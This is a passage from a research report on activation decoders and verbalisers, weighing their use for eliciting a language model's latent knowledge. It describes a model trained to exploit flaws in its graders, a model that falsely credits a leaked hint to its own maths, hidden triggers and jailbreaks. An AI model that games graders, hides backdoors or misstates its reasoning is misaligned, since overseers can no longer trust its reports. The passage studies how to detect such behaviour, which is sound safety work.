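The descriptions have faults, but they have led researchers to findings they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers guessed that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found such data. With a question-answering decoder, they would have had difficulty thinking of the right question to ask.

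### Descriptions that predict what the model does

Developers can check a decoder against the target model's observable behaviour. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) first pass the activations through an encoder, which has 32,768 learned concepts, each a direction in the space of activations, and keeps only the 16 strongest for each token. The decoder receives these concepts and a question, but never the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

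Most of the training uses web text cut into three stretches of 16 tokens. The target reads the first two, and the decoder gets the concepts from the second and has to predict the third. If s₁, …, s₁₆ are the tokens of the third stretch and E is the encoder's output, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E).

This rewards predicting the text's actual continuation, which differs slightly from what the target would write. Huang and colleagues also tried training on what the target would write and got slightly worse results. In a second phase, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about a user, using dialogues in which the target's own replies had been consistent with that assumption.

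They then tried the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the dangerous action in 50% of cases, compared with under 30% for every other method, including asking the target itself. But for another type of jailbreak, removing the narrow channel more than tripled the decoder's success.

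The channel lets a person check a surprising answer against the concepts behind it. When the target refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half the cases. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description, written by a separate process, that mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. This shows that the target represented something legal but, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, not that this caused the refusal.

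The other example has better support. The target model sometimes ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared in the decoder's output for about 30% of such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

The three training signals reward different things, and each leaves room for a different failure in the vault:

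| Training signal | What earns a low loss | How a hidden theft could go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Matching answers that somebody could supply | The decoder answers as a reader of the visible evidence would |
| Reconstruction | Text that helps rebuild the activation | The theft accounts for little of the activation's variance, or a false claim costs almost nothing |
| Prediction | Concepts that help predict what comes next | The fake looks the same on camera, so knowing about it doesn't improve the forecast |

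The last column is inference, since these experiments on language models did not test the vault example. In the prediction case, a predictor may need to infer the theft to forecast the footage, but a decoder with access to the predictor's concept "the camera will show a diamond" can forecast the footage without information about the theft. The decoder would need that information only if the training questions covered some later consequence, such as the thief trying to sell the diamond.

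### Whether the decoder could have guessed

An accurate description may still reveal nothing about the target's internals. The decoder might recover the prompt from the activations and answer from that, or it might use facts it already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

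They first repeated a standard test in which a decoder reads activations from a prompt about, say, the United States, and has to name its currency. They compared LatentQA decoders with copies of the same model that got the prompt as ordinary text and no activations. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the scores were:

| Model | LatentQA decoder | Same model, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
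| Ministral 8B | 61% | 68% |

The activations gave the decoder no advantage, so success on this test can't show that it reads anything private.

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues built the shortcut deliberately. They trained one model to reconstruct the original text from activations, then had another model answer questions using only the reconstructed text. Given one layer's activations at every token, this two-step method did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most of the six kinds of fact. On currencies, for example, it scored 82% and the decoder scored 79%. Bauer and colleagues call the shortcut *text inversion*. It is the closest method in these experiments to the human simulator, because it works out what text was visible and answers as a reader of that text would.

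The two policies can be distinguished only if the target has learned something that isn't in its prompt and that the decoder hasn't learned. Li and colleagues therefore invented people and trained the target on their biographies. The prompts mentioned only a person's name, and the decoder had to give the person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. In one version the attributes fitted the names, in another the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made up.

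| Version | Text only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

These are averages over the six attributes for Llama. The decoder did well only when the answer could be guessed from a name. When it read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, it was better at giving the unshuffled facts, which the target had never learned.

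The researchers also reversed the setup by teaching the fantasies to the decoder but not to the target. A faithful decoder should then get everything wrong, but this one got 27% right on average. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even a lucky guess came from the decoder's own training.

This is the most important negative result about activation decoders, but it leaves open whether the facts were in the activations at all. A model that has read only a person's name may not retrieve their favourite board game until someone asks about it. When the decoder and the target had both learned the same made-up facts, a linear probe and the LatentQA decoder performed about equally, and neither performed well.

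Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, because the original data were not public. They trained a decoder only on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned shuffled facts about 100 invented people. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 35%, although the extra training data made no clear difference there. The decoder had never seen these facts, so some of its answers must have come from the activations. The copies themselves gave the right facts over 80% of the time on open-ended questions but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests the facts were not stored very robustly.

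The Taboo results also support the decoders, because the secret word exists only in the target's weights. Experiments that change an activation without changing the prompt provide further support. Huang and colleagues added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the activations of a target whose prompt was only "Hi." Their decoder named the concept much more often than a LatentQA decoder or the target itself did. Text inversion can't explain this, since the prompt contains nothing about concepts such as oceans or betrayal. But an added vector is unusually strong and clean, and it may be far easier to detect than information the target computes itself.

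Some other results are weaker evidence on this point. Huang and colleagues gave a target model the answer to a question about prime numbers, describing it as a "top-secret shortcut". The model falsely attributed its answer to clever mathematics, but their decoder revealed the hint. Because the hint was in the prompt, the decoder could have found it by recovering the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model from earlier work, which had read invented research about known flaws in the systems that graded it and was then trained to exploit those flaws. Using their autoencoder, an auditing agent could find the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. However, the researchers had initialised the autoencoder from the same model, and they note that its starting weights therefore implicitly contained knowledge of the research. Its descriptions sometimes mentioned the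 fictitious Oxford study even when the prompt was quite general. An auditor may not care whether a clue came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights, but someone asking about a particular diamond would.

Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with the original text more directly. Using 32 different wordings, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about an author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document. The model apparently represented these attributes in a way it couldn't use when asked about them.

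That is a case of latent knowledge in this report's sense. The knowledge isn't privileged in every sense, because Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better still from the text alone. The method helped most on questions that a more capable reader could have answered from the text. Longer training and a better design didn't improve accuracy on the age of blog authors or on whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The second question concerns what the model would have done without the hint, and its activations may contain little about that.

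### What a model is ready to put into words

The decoders above produce sentences whether or not the target has anything verbal to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper published alongside Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, looks for the part of a model's computation that is ready to become words. Its method requires no trained decoder. For each layer ℓ, it calculates how a small change in an activation there would change the final layer at the same token and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

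J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. J_ℓ is an average over prompts because a single prompt would mix this general tendency with effects specific to that context.

The lists contained words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When a model read suspicious search results, words for a prompt injection appeared near the top of its list, and the lists for models in safety tests sometimes included "fake" or "fictional". These representations also affect what models do. When researchers suppressed the whole set, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone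 interrupted it. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

The more important finding for eliciting latent knowledge is that this part is small. Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and most of the features the model represents lie outside the set. Speech, grammar and much automatic inference continue without this part. The method also covers only single tokens, and a list of words doesn't show how they relate. "Diamond" and "fake" at the top of a list could mean that the diamond is fake or that the model has ruled that out.

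The paper doesn't establish whether anything in the rest of the computation would matter to a user, or whether a better tool could put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some of it can't be put into words at all. They give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that researchers can detect by other means but that the model may be unable to state. A model could well be unable to state the faint pattern in a billion card payments too.

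All these results also come from models that learned from human writing and therefore have many human concepts, so they provide little evidence about severe concept mismatch. A predictor trained only on footage from a vault would not have learned language, so its decoder could not start as a copy of it that can already write. Using one model to read another's activations is difficult even when both use language. In one test by Li and colleagues, a LatentQA decoder reading Llama's activations got 79% of currencies right when it was built from Llama and none when it was built from Ministral.

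### A decoder as a helper in amplification

In iterated amplification, H could use a decoder to read the activations of a copy of X as it answers, instead of relying only on its written answer. This might help with knowledge that H doesn't know how to ask about, since an autoencoder's verbaliser can describe activations without being given a question. The closest thing researchers have tested is the auditing agent, which combined many unreliable descriptions with its own conversations and sometimes reached the right conclusion. It investigated one model and didn't train a successor on its findings, so any conclusion about whole trees of questions is inference.

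A decoder trained on known answers could learn to translate the model's activations or to simulate the people who supplied the answers. The baseline has the same ambiguity, and using the decoder inside amplification would not remove it. Li and colleagues showed experimentally that a shortcut based on visible text can do about as well as a decoder on a common benchmark. It is a separate question whether a decoder would take that shortcut when the visible evidence had fooled the people who supplied its answers. The tampered Python programs of Roger and colleagues would be a good way to test this. Developers could train a decoder on the trusted programs and then ask it about the diamond in the untrusted ones.

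Errors would also accumulate. If H needs ten descriptions and each has an independent 85% chance of being right, roughly the best score that Bauer and colleagues report for avoiding invented details, all ten will be right only 20% of the time. Bauer and colleagues found that sampling repeatedly helps. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed were right 94.3% of the time. Ten answers of that quality would all be right 56% of the time, again assuming independent errors. However, only 19.4% of the questions had an answer that met this threshold, so H would have to do without most of the descriptions. Agreement also doesn't catch errors when every sample repeats the same wrong guess about what a person would think.

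False claims in these descriptions are usually close to the truth, which makes them harder to catch higher up the tree. A person who sees only the description of a scene has no reason to doubt a detail that fits it, as with the summary that reported an invitation to dance as a proposal of marriage. Distillation would then train the next X on labels that contain the error.

The decoder also has to remain accurate as X changes from round to round, and there is some encouraging evidence that it could. Karvonen and colleagues applied their decoders to fine-tuned models without retraining the decoders, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of the same model, though they didn't study it carefully. But amplification would involve many more rounds of change than these tests did, and at some point the developers would need new training answers for a model that knows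 more than they do.

The method could require too much computation to be practical. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens takes about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several activations at once. This worked better than describing single activations for finding where a model had made up a result, as long as the averaged stretch stayed within the made-up part. It worked worse for finding the secret word in Taboo, which tends to show up at one point. H would have to know in advance which kind of information to look for in order to choose between the two approaches.

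### Decoders as authors of labels

Imitative generalisation could use decoders to write the labels on an annotated network. Humans are supposed to use their prior to reject labels that don't fit the network's structure, but they need evidence to judge the fit. A fluent description such as "fluffy white coat" doesn't provide that evidence by itself.

One way to check a label is to see what else activates the part of the network it describes. Huang and colleagues do this for their concepts, and some of the results would mislead a casual reader. In one example, the target model's instructions indicated that the user was male, and two of the relevant concepts were described as being about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use these concepts as signs of a man, but someone reading the labels literally would have thought them irrelevant. A label can therefore fit the examples someone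 looked at without describing what the network uses that part for.

A stronger check is to change the network's activations and see how its output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, where Claude was evidently planning to end on "rabbit", and edited everything related to rabbits to be about mice. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

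Developers could test the husky network in the same way. They would change "fluffy white coat" to "smooth brown coat" in a label and add the resulting difference to the activations. If the network then stops predicting "husky", the label has some connection with the prediction. But the reconstructor could have learned that "fluffy white coat" stands for snow. The edit would then remove the snow, and the test would seem to confirm the false label. To catch this, developers would also have to try pictures of huskies on grass or trace the network's connections back to the pixels. This failure is an inference, but the finding that reconstruction barely separates a true account from one with a falsified claim suggests that the problem is real.

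A description of an activation also covers only one case at one point in the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method gives no insight into the algorithms a model runs. In imitative generalisation, the learned description z has to contain rules that people can apply to new cases, such as how ears, coat and tail together lead to "husky". Someone would have to infer those rules from many separate descriptions, and the search would favour whichever version people found plausible. This would add a reward for sounding plausible that reconstruction training does not have.
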